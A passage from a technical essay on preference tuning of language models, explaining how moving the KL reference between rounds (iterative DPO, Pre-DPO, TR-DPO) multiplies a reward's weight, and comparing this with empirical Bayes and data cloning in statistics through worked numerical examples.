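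A developer can also combine the two kinds of reference. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) penalizes distance from the previous policy to stabilize training and distance from the original model to limit overall drift. The paper studies a game in which a policy's reward depends on its opponent, but the effect is easy to see with a fixed reward. If both penalties have a coefficient of 1, the number of copies of the reward in the policy after each round is the average of 1 and the previous number. The count goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1 without passing it. A's probability rises to 0.28, 0.32 and 0.34 on its way to 0.37. The reference can therefore move without any double counting, as long as the objective still penalizes distance from the original model.

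### Training without an anchor

If the developer removes the penalty, one reward can push the policy indefinitely. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) traces this to how policy-gradient methods compute updates. These methods sample a response and change its logit, an unnormalized log-probability, in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, usually a running prediction of the reward the policy will get.

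In one example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which has a reward of 1, or "party", which has a reward of 0.5. The model starts with a 50% probability of choosing each word. The baseline starts at 0 and, after each attempt, moves to the reward just received.

1. The model tries "wedding". The advantage is 1, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 73%.
2. It tries "party". The advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the logit of "party" falls and "wedding" rises to 82%.
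3. It tries "party" again. The baseline is now 0.5, so the advantage is zero and nothing changes.
4. It tries "wedding" again. The advantage is 0.5, and "wedding" rises to 88%.

Every later switch between the two words favors "wedding" again, and its probability approaches 100%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the rewards since the second attempt.

Turner and Einhorn propose a separate baseline for each action. After the model has tried both words once, each baseline equals the reward for that word, so all advantages are zero and learning stops with "wedding" at 62%. Each word's logit has risen by exactly its reward, which is equivalent to tilting the starting policy once at beta = 1, without using a KL penalty.

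The idea worked less well in a small neural network. Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with payoffs that made alternating between cooperation and defection the best strategy. PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, learned to alternate almost at once. The modified method avoided collapse, but its results differed between trials and depended on implementation details. Its policies tended to alternate at first, then drift toward either the predicted mixture or a uniform distribution. Turner and Einhorn thought the uniform distribution more likely, which would mean the reward had no lasting effect. They also tried to compare the methods on text adventure games, but the language models never learned to play.

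One reader of the post argued that the oscillation comes from estimating the baseline with a constant learning rate, and that collapse onto one action comes from too little exploration. Turner replied that the modified method converges even with a constant learning rate. The reader's limited point about the baseline is sound, because a policy that maximizes reward will favor "wedding" even with a perfect baseline. But this also supports Turner's wider claim that the objective doesn't limit the total update.

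Other readers, like the critics of the Bayesian reading, wanted the model to settle completely on the best option in choices such as ice cream or a slap in the face, or saving a life or committing murder. Turner answered that he thinks of reward as shaping how a network makes decisions, and that good decisions don't require unlimited reinforcement. How serious the objection is depends on the scale of the rewards. One reader's example gave a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. If both actions started out equally likely, a single tilt at beta = 1 would reduce the probability of the dangerous one to about one in 24,000, which could still be too high for a robot that shelves boxes all day.

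Turner later added that he thought preference tuning contributed less to mode collapse than he had believed when he wrote the post, but he stood by the analysis under its assumptions.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, gives a more general account that needs no baseline errors. They assume exact gradients and a policy that chooses among separate outcomes. The log-odds between two outcomes i and j then change at the rate

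p(i) × advantage(i) − p(j) × advantage(j),

where p is the current probability and the advantage is the reward minus the policy's average reward. The abstract says that log-ratios evolve linearly in the reward difference and that the ratios therefore diverge exponentially. The theorem itself gives a rate that changes during training. With only A and B and a reward gap g, the rate is 2 × p(A) × p(B) × g, which shrinks as A takes over. The odds for A then grow roughly in proportion to training time, and the log-odds grow more and more slowly, though without limit. Exact rounds with a moving reference do raise the log-odds by a constant amount each time, so the odds grow exponentially in the number of rounds.

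Plain policy gradients can also come to favor one of several equally good outcomes. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two goals of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A standard policy-gradient method reached both goals early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the one with more paths. An exact tilt would have preserved the initial ratio of the goals' probabilities, however many times a developer repeated it. Adding a KL penalty toward a fixed reference changes the objective so that its optimum has finite odds between the goals, although Sinha and colleagues describe the drift as unavoidable even with a KL penalty.

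### Repeated rounds as steps of an optimizer

Researchers in optimization can reply that nothing here is counted twice. Gradient ascent may take hundreds of steps, all computed from the same function, and nobody would say that it counts the function hundreds of times. The number of steps determines how close it gets to the maximum. Tuning with a moving reference is a standard method of this kind, called mirror descent. Each step maximizes the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. When the points are probability distributions and the distance is the KL divergence, the step is the tilt. K is then the number of steps and 1/beta the step size. On this view, a fixed reference at beta = 1 stops the optimization early, and A's 37% is an unfinished result.

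The method also converges quickly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that after K exact rounds the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

beta × log(coverage) / K.

Coverage is the number of responses the original model needs, on average, to produce one with the highest reward. The bound comes from comparing a best response with one whose reward is lower by g. Each round divides the worse response's relative probability by exp(g/beta), so K rounds can overcome a large initial advantage for the worse response. In the example, coverage is 5, and after five rounds the bound is 0.32, while the true shortfall is 0.05. The bound depends only on the logarithm of coverage, so a model that produces the best response once in a million attempts needs less than nine times as many rounds as the example to reach the same bound.

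A single round at a much smaller beta has the same target, but one practical advantage of moving there in stages is that better models generate better training data. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of sampled responses, refreshing the model between rounds makes a useful response at least as likely to appear. If the original model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, forty samples from it include a right answer with probability 33%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, five batches of eight, with an exact tilt at beta = 1 after each, include a right answer with probability 99.7%. Extra epochs on the original forty samples can't make up the difference, because they add no new responses.

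The other advantage concerns the path of training. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method on which PPO builds, and construct a problem where it fails badly even though the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. The average reward rises steadily during training, but the probability of the best response first falls to almost zero. With that response so rare, the gradient that could restore it nearly vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse, and it occurs even with exact gradients, so noise is not the cause.

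A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't keep the best response from almost disappearing during training. For the policy to come close to the maximum reward, the penalty has to be so weak that it takes effect too late. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round. The policy stays near its current reference, where optimization is easier, and the gains accumulate over rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round ends close enough to its exact target, the final model keeps nearly the same convergence rate and, for most prompts, every intermediate model gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did. In a simplified class of models with frozen features, a version of PPO with resets avoids the exponential scaling on their hard problem.

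Kimi K2 is trained without a separate reference model, but its training loss contains the ratio of the new policy to the one that produced the latest batch, which acts as a penalty toward a moving reference. The paper on ProRL, another training method, reports that a penalty toward a fixed reference came to dominate the loss and slowed learning, so ProRL resets the reference periodically.

### What the optimizer's reply assumes about the reward

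The reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the developer wants only the highest reward, and it is most convincing when a program checks the answers. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, with right-or-wrong rewards, each exact round multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/beta). At beta = 1, a model that starts at 1% is right 60% of the time after five rounds and 99.6% after ten. The limit is the original model restricted to right answers, as in Dymetman's work. Reward maximization and Bayesian conditioning therefore lead to the same final policy here, and extra rounds only bring the model closer to it.

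Annotators' rewards are graded, so the two goals differ. Maximizing reward in the example means always giving A, and it would mean the same if annotators had preferred A 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The size of the gap affects only how many rounds this takes. The reward model was fitted to reproduce the annotators' shares, but after enough rounds the tuned model reflects only which response had the larger share. Statisticians use the same effect deliberately in data cloning, repeating a dataset to find the peak of its likelihood, but they don't treat the resulting concentration as a measure of certainty.

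A proof about iterative DPO shows how easily matching preferences can be confused with maximizing reward. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that every round with a moving reference brings the policy closer, in KL divergence, to an optimal policy. It defines that policy as proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the preference-matching policy and gives A 70% in the example. The proof assumes that this policy has the highest possible average reward, but a policy that always gives A has a higher one. At beta = 1, the divergence of the matching policy from the tuned policy falls from 0.58 to 0.23, 0.03 and 0.01 over three rounds, then rises to 0.12 after the fourth and 0.30 after the fifth. The inequality holds if the optimal policy is the one that always gives A, which makes it another convergence result for mirror descent.

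The same paper contains a procedure that converges to the intended distribution despite its moving reference. In self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, the preferred responses come from a fixed dataset of good answers and the rejected ones from the previous model. Li and colleagues use an earlier result that each exact round multiplies the model's probabilities by

(target(y)/previous(y))^(1/beta),

where the target is the distribution that produced the good answers. The factor compares the target with what the model already does, so it approaches 1 as the model approaches the target. For beta of at least 1, the divergence from the target shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/beta or better in every round. If the target gives A 70% and beta is 2, A's probability goes from 0.2 to 0.43, 0.57 and 0.64 and never passes 0.7. Iterative DPO overshoots because annotators' preference for A over B stays the same however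 often the model already gives A.

The reply also assumes that the reward is right. If ten annotators are drawn from a population that prefers A 70 to 30, there is a 5% chance that most of them pick B. If six do, one round at beta = 1 lowers A's probability from 20% to 14%, and ten rounds with the same reward and a moving reference lower it to 0.4%. Huang and colleagues treat the reward as given, as does the rest of the mirror-descent theory, so their guarantees cover how well the policy maximizes the learned reward, not how well that reward reflects people's preferences.

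### Where real rounds depart from the identity

In practice, a training round rarely completes a full tilt. If each round covers only half the distance in log-odds, ten rounds add up to about five copies of the reward. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting a new batch, so the number of times the reference changed can be a poor guide to the weight of the reward. The policy's distance from the original model is a better guide. Dividing the change in log-odds between two responses by their reward gap gives the effective number of copies at beta = 1. If A has gone from 20% to 58%, that number is two, regardless of how many rounds it took.

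Different pairs of responses may give different answers, because a network can't adjust each probability separately. Training on one prompt also changes the responses to others. With a fixed reference, the next round still aims at the same target, so it has a chance to correct any error this causes. With a moving reference, the error becomes part of the next target. If round k misses its target by a factor exp(error_k(y)), the final policy is proportional to

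original(y) × exp(K × r(y)/beta + error_1(y) + ... + error_K(y)).

Errors that point in the same direction grow along with the reward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) identifies the same problem in iterative DPO, where a model distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next round's reference and distorts that round's objective. Huang and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires the error allowed in each round to shrink faster than 1/T², where T is the number of rounds.

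Sampling adds its own errors. The exact tilt changes the probability of every possible response, but a developer can only score the responses that the model produces. If a good response is missing from a batch, its reward does not directly raise its probability, which may even fall as training makes the sampled responses more likely. If the resulting model becomes the next reference, a response that lost probability this way is less likely to appear in the next batch.

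## Using data twice in statistics: empirical Bayes and data cloning

When a tuned model becomes the reference for another round of tuning on the same preference pairs, the prior and the update both come from the same data. Two established statistical methods share this feature. In empirical Bayes, an analyst estimates a prior from a dataset and then updates it on that dataset. In data cloning, an analyst enters one dataset many times, as if each copy were new data. Tuning with a moving reference is closer to data cloning. Empirical Bayes is a more reassuring comparison because it often gives good answers, but it reuses the data in a much more limited way.

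### Fitting a prior to many groups

Empirical Bayes suits problems with many similar unknowns, such as the true average score of each school in a district. *Bayesian Empirical Bayes* (Wu, Weinstein and Blei, 2025) describes the classical version, which assumes the unknowns are all independent draws from one prior. The analyst doesn't know this prior, so she looks for the one that best fits the whole dataset. She then applies Bayes' rule to each unknown as if she had known the prior in advance.

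Suppose five schools have measured averages of 71.5, 70.5, 70, 69.5 and 68.5, each with a sampling variance of 1 because only some pupils took the test. The analyst assumes that the true averages follow a normal distribution and estimates its mean as 70. The measured averages have a variance of 1.25. Sampling noise accounts for 1 of that, which leaves 0.25 for real differences between schools. The fitted prior is therefore normal with mean 70 and variance 0.25.

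For normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 4 and the top school's measurement has a precision of 1, so the posterior mean for that school is

(4 × 70 + 1 × 71.5) / 5 = 70.3,

and the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.20. The 95% interval runs from 69.4 to 71.2.

This interval is too narrow. It treats 70 as the known mean of the prior, when it is really an average of five noisy numbers with a variance of 1.25/5 = 0.25. Since the prior mean has a weight of 0.8 in the result, the uncertainty about it adds 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16 to the posterior variance. The correct variance is 0.36, and the interval should run from 69.1 to 71.5. The error shrinks as the number of schools grows:

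| Schools | Variance from empirical Bayes | Correct variance | How often the nominal 95% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 85.6% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 90.2% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 92.6% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.208 | 94.5% |

These figures assume that the variance of 0.25 between schools is exactly right. Uncertainty about that number lowers coverage further.

The estimate of 70.3 is sound, even though the top school's score helped set its own prior. An analyst who wanted to use that score only once could build the prior from the other four schools, whose mean is 69.625. Allowing for the uncertainty in that mean, the prior variance would be 0.25 + 1.25/4 = 0.5625. Updating this prior with the top school's score of 71.5 again gives a mean of 70.3, with a variance of 0.36, so using the score twice made the analyst overconfident but did not change her estimate.

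Empirical Bayes can also fail more severely, by fitting a prior with no variance. The variance of 1.25 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, the usual correction for a small sample. Maximum likelihood divides by five, which gives exactly 1, and sampling noise alone can explain that. With no variance in the prior, the analyst would conclude that every school's true average is exactly 70. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2025) warn about such degenerate fits in *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration*.

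### The dispute over using the data twice

Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian statistician, reportedly said that only an empirical Bayesian was worse than a frequentist, the Bayesians' traditional opponent. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, argue that there is a serious technical objection behind the joke. An empirical Bayesian picks a prior to suit the data, then computes a posterior from the same data as if the prior had come first. This uses the data twice, so the result is not a coherent summary of belief under any one model of the parameters and the data.

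Besides narrowing the intervals, fitting the prior to the data makes the answer depend on how the analyst fits it. In the schools example, two standard estimates of the same variance gave 0.25 and 0. Rognon-Vael and Rossell add that sequential updating breaks down. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches, but if the prior depends on the data, the second batch changes the prior that the analyst used for the first.

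I. J. Good, another Bayesian, defended empirical Bayes as an approximation to a full hierarchical model, in which the parameters of the prior have their own prior, called a hyperprior. The exact calculation averages over all plausible values of those parameters. Empirical Bayes uses only the values that make the data most probable, which Good called type II maximum likelihood. If the hyperprior is nearly flat, those values are also close to the most probable ones under the full model. With many groups, the data usually rule out most other values, so averaging would hardly change the answer.

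Lindley's own remedy, published with J. J. Deely in 1981, was to do the full Bayesian calculation. In the schools example, a flat hyperprior on the district mean gives the top school a posterior mean of 70.3 and a variance of 0.36, the same as building its prior from the other four schools. The calculation uses each of the five scores only once. Polson and colleagues see later corrections for narrow intervals, such as Laird and Louis's 1987 proposal, as an implicit return to this approach.

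They accept Good's defense where its conditions hold. Their example is William DuMouchel's method for monitoring drug safety, which compares the number of reports of each side effect for each drug with the number expected. Thousands of combinations of drugs and side effects help to estimate the prior's five parameters. A full Bayesian analysis gives nearly identical answers.

Their main target is recent work by David Blei of Columbia University, including *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*. That paper extends the method to data with more structure than a list of schools. In a table of genes and patients, for example, the analyst may assume that reordering the rows or columns does not change the joint distribution. A theorem then determines the general form of the prior, leaving one unknown to estimate. For a list of schools this unknown is the common prior, and for a table it is a function, which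 Wu and colleagues represent with a neural network. They fit the function by maximum likelihood and treat the result as known.

Wu and colleagues present this as an approximation to the full posterior. A dataset comes from a single true value of the unknown object, so the object's posterior should concentrate on that value as the data grow. Averaging over all possible functions would also be hard to compute. They acknowledge that the amount of data needed is an open theoretical question.

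Polson and colleagues reply that the theorem gives the form of the prior but leaves the analyst to estimate the rest, often from a single table. Ignoring the uncertainty in a function can do more harm than ignoring it in DuMouchel's five parameters, because a function has far more freedom. They also find the name misleading, since Deely and Lindley used "Bayes empirical Bayes" for a method that does put a prior on the prior. They think modern computing has removed most of the practical reason for the shortcut.

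The two sides largely agree that empirical Bayes approximates a hierarchical model, but they disagree about when the approximation is good enough, and the evidence doesn't settle this. Wu and colleagues judge their methods mainly by the accuracy of the estimates. In data on 226 genes from 251 breast-cancer patients, their method recovered the original values better than two other empirical Bayes methods when the added noise was high. This doesn't resolve a complaint about the width of intervals. Polson and colleagues argue mostly from theory, and they concede that hyperpriors can be hard to specify and that their preferred models can be slow to compute in high dimensions.

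Rognon-Vael and Rossell find that in some regression problems, empirical Bayes can identify the relevant variables under weaker conditions than full Bayes. In their examples, the two approaches often agreed but differed moderately in some cases, including a colon cancer study.

### Where more groups do not help

Good's defense also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Suppose she wants the average true score of 100 schools. Empirical Bayes gives each school a variance of 0.20 and treats the errors as independent, so it gives the average a variance of 0.20/100 = 0.002. But every school's estimate depends on the same fitted mean, so an error in that mean shifts them all together. The correct variance is 0.01, the variance of an average of 100 measurements that each have variance 1.

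The nominal 95% interval for the average therefore contains the true value only 62% of the time. Adding more schools doesn't help, because both variances shrink at the same rate. Empirical Bayes uses the measured average as a prior mean, treats it as certain, and then uses it again as data. The error in the fitted mean cancels when two schools are compared, so the variance of their difference is correct.

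*Parametric Mean-Field Empirical Bayes in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Lee and Deb, 2026) proves a similar result for regressions with many coefficients and weak signals. If the number of coefficients is well below the sample size to the power 2/3, the fitted prior gives nearly the right posterior for any single coefficient. For a weighted sum of coefficients, this holds only if the weights nearly cancel or fall on a small share of the coefficients. An average over all the coefficients meets neither condition, and Lee and Deb provide adjusted intervals for such cases.

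*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, including Blei, 2026) demonstrates a worse failure. It combines one randomized experiment with many observational studies of the same effect, each with an unknown bias. If the analyst estimates both the mean and the variance of these biases from the same results, the fitted mean bias accounts for the whole gap between the observational studies and the experiment. Once that mean is subtracted, the studies agree on average with the experiment, and the calculation treats them as independent confirmation. The estimate remains exactly the same as the experiment's, but the reported variance falls with every study added.

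The paper demonstrates this with data from a field experiment on household water use in Atlanta. The researchers treated a small subset of the data as the experiment and created biased studies from the rest. In the small experiment, the estimated effect of a letter comparing households' water use was −1.40, with a 95% interval from −4.89 to 2.08. Adding the biased studies left the estimate at −1.40 but narrowed the interval to between −1.84 and −0.97. The estimate from the full experiment was −0.48, which is outside the narrower interval.

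The researchers fixed the problem by estimating the biases from separate calibration data. These data came from studies of a fake treatment that had no effect, so any apparent effect had to be bias. The combined estimate moved to −0.58, with an interval from −0.90 to −0.27. Polson and colleagues praise the idea but note that it still ignores the uncertainty in the fitted biases.

### Copying the data on purpose

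Data cloning copies one dataset K times and treats the copies as if they were independent. Campbell and Lele (2013), in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, explain it by imagining K people who independently run the same experiment and happen to get identical data. The posterior is then proportional to prior × likelihood^K. As K grows, the posterior's peak approaches the maximum likelihood estimate, so statisticians can use Bayesian software to find that estimate in models where maximizing the likelihood directly is difficult.

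Suppose the prior for an unknown quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and four observations, each with variance 1, have an average of 1. The prior has a precision of 1, and each copy of the data adds 4. After K copies, the posterior mean is 4K/(4K + 1) and the variance is 1/(4K + 1). In the table, coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the true value across repetitions with new true values and new data.

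| Copies (K) | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Coverage | Variance × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.111 | 85% | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 63% | 0.238 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 34% | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 16% | 0.249 |

The raw variance is far too small, so practitioners multiply it by K. The last column shows the result approaching 0.25, the variance of an average of four observations. With this correction, the intervals cover the true value about 95% of the time. Son and Wang (2025) state the general result behind this correction in *Particle Data Cloning for Complex Ordinary Differential Equations*. For large K, the cloned posterior is approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, with variance 1/K times the large-sample variance of that estimate.

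The correction restores the spread but not the influence of the prior. With five copies, the mean stays at 0.95, while correctly using the data once gives 0.80. This is an advantage for data cloning, since the goal is an estimate that doesn't depend on the prior.

Cloning data differs from applying Bayes' rule to the same data again. In *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data*, Holcblat and Grønneberg (2018) prove that conditioning on the same data again leaves the posterior unchanged, which is the general form of the earlier point about copying one annotator's choice. They conclude that an analyst who gets a different "posterior" from a second use has no formal Bayesian justification for it. In the example, a correct second update would leave the mean at 0.80 and the variance at 0.20.

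Copying the data also can't distinguish between parameter values that fit it equally well. If several values do, the cloned posterior approaches the original prior restricted to those values. Campbell and Lele test for this by running the procedure with different priors and checking whether the answers agree. For data on nylon production, four priors led to the same estimates of four parameters but clearly different estimates of two others, even with 500 to 1,000 copies. Dymetman's result for binary rewards has the same form, since right answers keep their relative probabilities from the original model.

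### How far the comparison with tuning holds

Wheeler, Abkemeier and Ionides (2025), in *Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization*, describe data cloning as a loop in which each posterior becomes the next prior and the analyst applies the same likelihood again. After m updates, the posterior is proportional to

prior × likelihood^m.

They build on this idea to find maximum likelihood estimates for complex models, including a model of measles in 20 British towns. Replacing the prior with the original model and the likelihood with exp(r/beta) gives the formula for tuning with a moving reference, where K rounds have an effective temperature of beta/K. The highest-reward response corresponds to the maximum likelihood estimate.

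The schools example shows how this differs from empirical Bayes. If the analyst repeats the empirical Bayes procedure, she fits the same prior to the same scores and gets 70.3 for the top school every time. If she instead uses that school's posterior as its next prior and enters its score of 71.5 again, the estimate rises to 70.5. After ten uses of the score, it is 71.1, with a variance of 0.07. The estimate rises because the loop carries everything the score contributed to the posterior into the next prior, whereas in empirical Bayes the school's score has a weight of only one fifth in its own prior mean, or one hundredth if there are 100 schools.

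Data cloning is an imperfect model of tuning. The error in cloning would be to treat the copies as new observations. Twenty real observations with an average of 1 would justify a mean of 0.95 and a variance of 0.048. But as noted earlier, tuning counts the reward again even on new preference pairs, if they come from people with the same tastes. Cloning therefore resembles tuning most closely in how many times the reward counts. It resembles tuning in its use of data only when the pairs are the same, as in Pre-DPO.

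Developers also skip the correction. Statisticians read the location of the peak from a cloned posterior and then multiply its variance by K, but a language model samples its responses directly from the concentrated distribution. A distribution over texts has no obvious variance to rescale, and rescaling alone would not restore the original model's influence.

Empirical Bayes is nevertheless exactly linked to tuning with a moving reference. One standard way to fit a prior is expectation-maximization, which Rognon-Vael and Rossell use for their own models. Each step computes every group's posterior under the current prior, then adjusts the prior to match those posteriors as closely as possible. In tuning, each prompt is a group, the response is the unknown, and exp(r/beta) acts as the likelihood. If the prior can take any form for each prompt, the best match is the posterior itself, so each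 step of the algorithm is exactly one round of tuning with a moving reference.

The two methods differ in how freely the prior can adapt. The comparison with ordinary empirical Bayes would be exact if the developer let the reference change only through a few parameters shared by many prompts, such as one number for how strongly to favor short responses. The developer would fit these parameters to all the prompts together, then apply the reward once to each prompt. With 10,000 similar prompts, no single prompt would have much influence on its own reference. A real network falls between the two methods, because prompts share its parameters but it has enough parameters to learn a good deal about each prompt separately.

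Even this restricted reference would prevent double counting only for preferences that are specific to a prompt. In the schools example, the measured scores keep the fitted mean at 70. If annotators prefer shorter responses on every prompt, nothing similar limits how far the shared parameter moves. Each posterior favors shorter responses than the prior did, so each step of the fit shifts the reference further toward shorter responses.

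## Training again on the same preference pairs

Double counting should be easiest to find when the reference model has already been trained on the same preference pairs. Pan and colleagues did this with Pre-DPO, and judges preferred their models' responses to those from ordinary DPO. Other researchers updated the reference model while going through a single dataset and found larger gains. If the annotators' choices now count for too much, we still need to explain why the responses look better.

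### Tuning the original model a second time

Pre-DPO tunes the original model twice on the same pairs, the second time with the first run's model as the reference. The first run can use either DPO or SimPO, a related method that needs no reference.

Pan and colleagues explain the benefit by the weight DPO gives each pair. Training pushes up the log-odds of the chosen response c over the rejected response d with a force proportional to

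weight = sigmoid(beta × log[reference(c)/reference(d)] − beta × log[policy(c)/policy(d)]).

In ordinary DPO the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every pair's weight starts at 0.5. With a tuned reference, a pair's weight starts above 0.5 if the first run moved toward the chosen response and below 0.5 if it moved away. Pan and colleagues argue that this directs training toward pairs the model can learn and away from pairs that conflict with those.

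In the running example, annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, the original model gives A 20%, and one round at beta = 1 raises that to 37%. Suppose a second run starts from the original model again but uses the 37% model as its reference. It initially gives a weight of 0.70 to pairs where annotators chose A and 0.30 to pairs where they chose B. The net push toward A is 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.40, compared with 0.20 at the start of the first run. When the policy reaches 37%, both weights are 0.5 and the push is still 0.20. It reaches zero only at 58%, where the reward has been applied twice.

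The optimum therefore doubles the tilt if both runs use the same beta. But in Pan and colleagues' best settings, the second beta was usually much larger, so the second run adds a smaller tilt than the first. The table covers the four models whose reference was trained with DPO. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges each response against one from a GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

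| Model | Beta, first run | Beta, second run | Tilt added by second run | AlpacaEval 2 gain | Arena-Hard gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 0.005 | 0.2 | 2.5% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% | 1.1 | 5.9 |

With the four SimPO references included, the average gains are 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. Only Llama 3.2 3B Instruct has a target with twice the tilt. For the Qwen base model, the target hardly changes, yet the AlpacaEval 2 score rises by 2.6 points, so a stronger target can't fully explain the gains.

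Real runs may also end far from their targets. At beta = 0.005, a 70 to 30 split requires a shift of about 170 in log-odds, and Pan and colleagues went through the data only once per run. The second run has to cover the same distance as the first before it can add anything. After training, the weights were higher for Pre-DPO than for DPO, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign of better data use. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the higher weights could also be a sign that the second run stopped short of a full second tilt, since two completed runs at the same beta would end with the same weights.

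Pre-DPO's gains did not come from more training alone. Two passes of ordinary DPO involve as much training as Pre-DPO but keep the original reference model. With two passes, the Llama base model scored 11.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and the Instruct model scored 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 with Pre-DPO.

Another of their experiments comes close to separating reuse of the pairs from reuse of the reward. They split a dataset at random into two halves and tuned a reference model on each. Both references should contain roughly the same reward, but only one was trained on the pairs used in the second run. Training on one half gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 11.6 with ordinary DPO, 12.9 with the reference from the other half, and 13.9 with the reference from the same half. For the other half, the scores were 13.9, 13.8 and 14.1. Reusing the pairs did no visible harm, but the experiment can't establish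 that it helped, because the same-half reference beat the other-half reference by only 1.0 and 0.3 points, while the ordinary DPO scores differed by 2.3 points between the two random halves.

### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, had earlier proposed changing the reference during a run. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The soft update blends the parameters of the two networks after every training step:

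reference ← alpha × policy + (1 − alpha) × reference.

The hard update copies the policy into the reference after every tau steps:

reference ← policy.

With alpha at 0.6, a value the paper often uses, the reference stays less than one step behind a policy that changes at a steady rate, so hardly any penalty can build up.

TR-DPO goes through the data once per run, so it can apply the reward many times without using any pair twice. sDPO is similar in this respect. *TPMM-DPO* describes it as dividing a dataset into parts and changing the reference model between them.

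The argument for moving the reference concerns the curvature of the loss. Write s for the expression inside the sigmoid in the weight formula, and w for the weight itself. For a single parameter, the second derivative of a pair's loss is

w × s'' + w × (1 − w) × (s')²,

where s' and s'' are the first and second derivatives of s. As the policy learns the pair, w falls from 0.5 toward zero and both terms shrink, so the loss flattens. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that DPO usually lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, which moves probability to texts outside the dataset. They hypothesize that a flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference returns every w to 0.5 and restores the curvature. But the same reset also lets the reward count again.

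The TR-DPO paper tests the idea on a tiny recurrent network that chooses sequences of actions. The network was first trained to imitate three sequences, then given 200 epochs of preference training on a single pair. Under DPO, some probability moved to sequences outside the pair. Under both versions of TR-DPO, those sequences became less likely and the chosen one became more likely. DPO's loss depends only on the two sequences in the pair, so the shift to other sequences comes from how the network learns, not from the target. The experiment can't reveal harm from overweighting the preference, because that preference is correct by construction.

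For Llama 3 8B, hard updates raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.5 points, from 18.2 to 27.7. The largest gain on Arena-Hard was 5.4 points, from 15.9 to 21.3, with soft updates. The DPO scores came from another team's paper. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later reported its own comparison of the two methods and also found gains in all four of its settings. On Arena-Hard, the Llama 3 base model's score rose from 23.0 to 31.0, but a Mistral 7B base model's score rose only from 7.9 to 9.5.

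The best frequency for updating the reference varied a great deal. The table gives results for hard updates, with the number of replacements calculated from the size of each dataset. The last column gives the percentages of comparisons that TR-DPO won and lost against DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Pythia 2.8B is a smaller model that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on human preferences about dialogue.

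| Steps between replacements | Replacements, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Replacements, Pythia 2.8B | Won and lost, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29 | 26.4 | – | – |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 | – | – |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 | 19 | 29.6, 51.0 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 | 9 | 39.8, 40.0 |
| 256 | 1 | 20.3 | 4 | 41.0, 35.0 |
| 512 | – | – | 2 | 41.8, 34.2 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 1 | 42.8, 34.6 |
| Never | 0 | 18.2 | 0 | – |

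Llama improved up to 14 replacements, while Pythia did best with one or two and lost clearly to DPO with 19. Performance should rise and then fall if each replacement gives the reward more weight and there is a best weight. Gorbatovski and colleagues had already chosen Pythia's beta for a good balance between quality and distance from the original model, which may have left less room for extra weight to help.

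### What a win rate can detect

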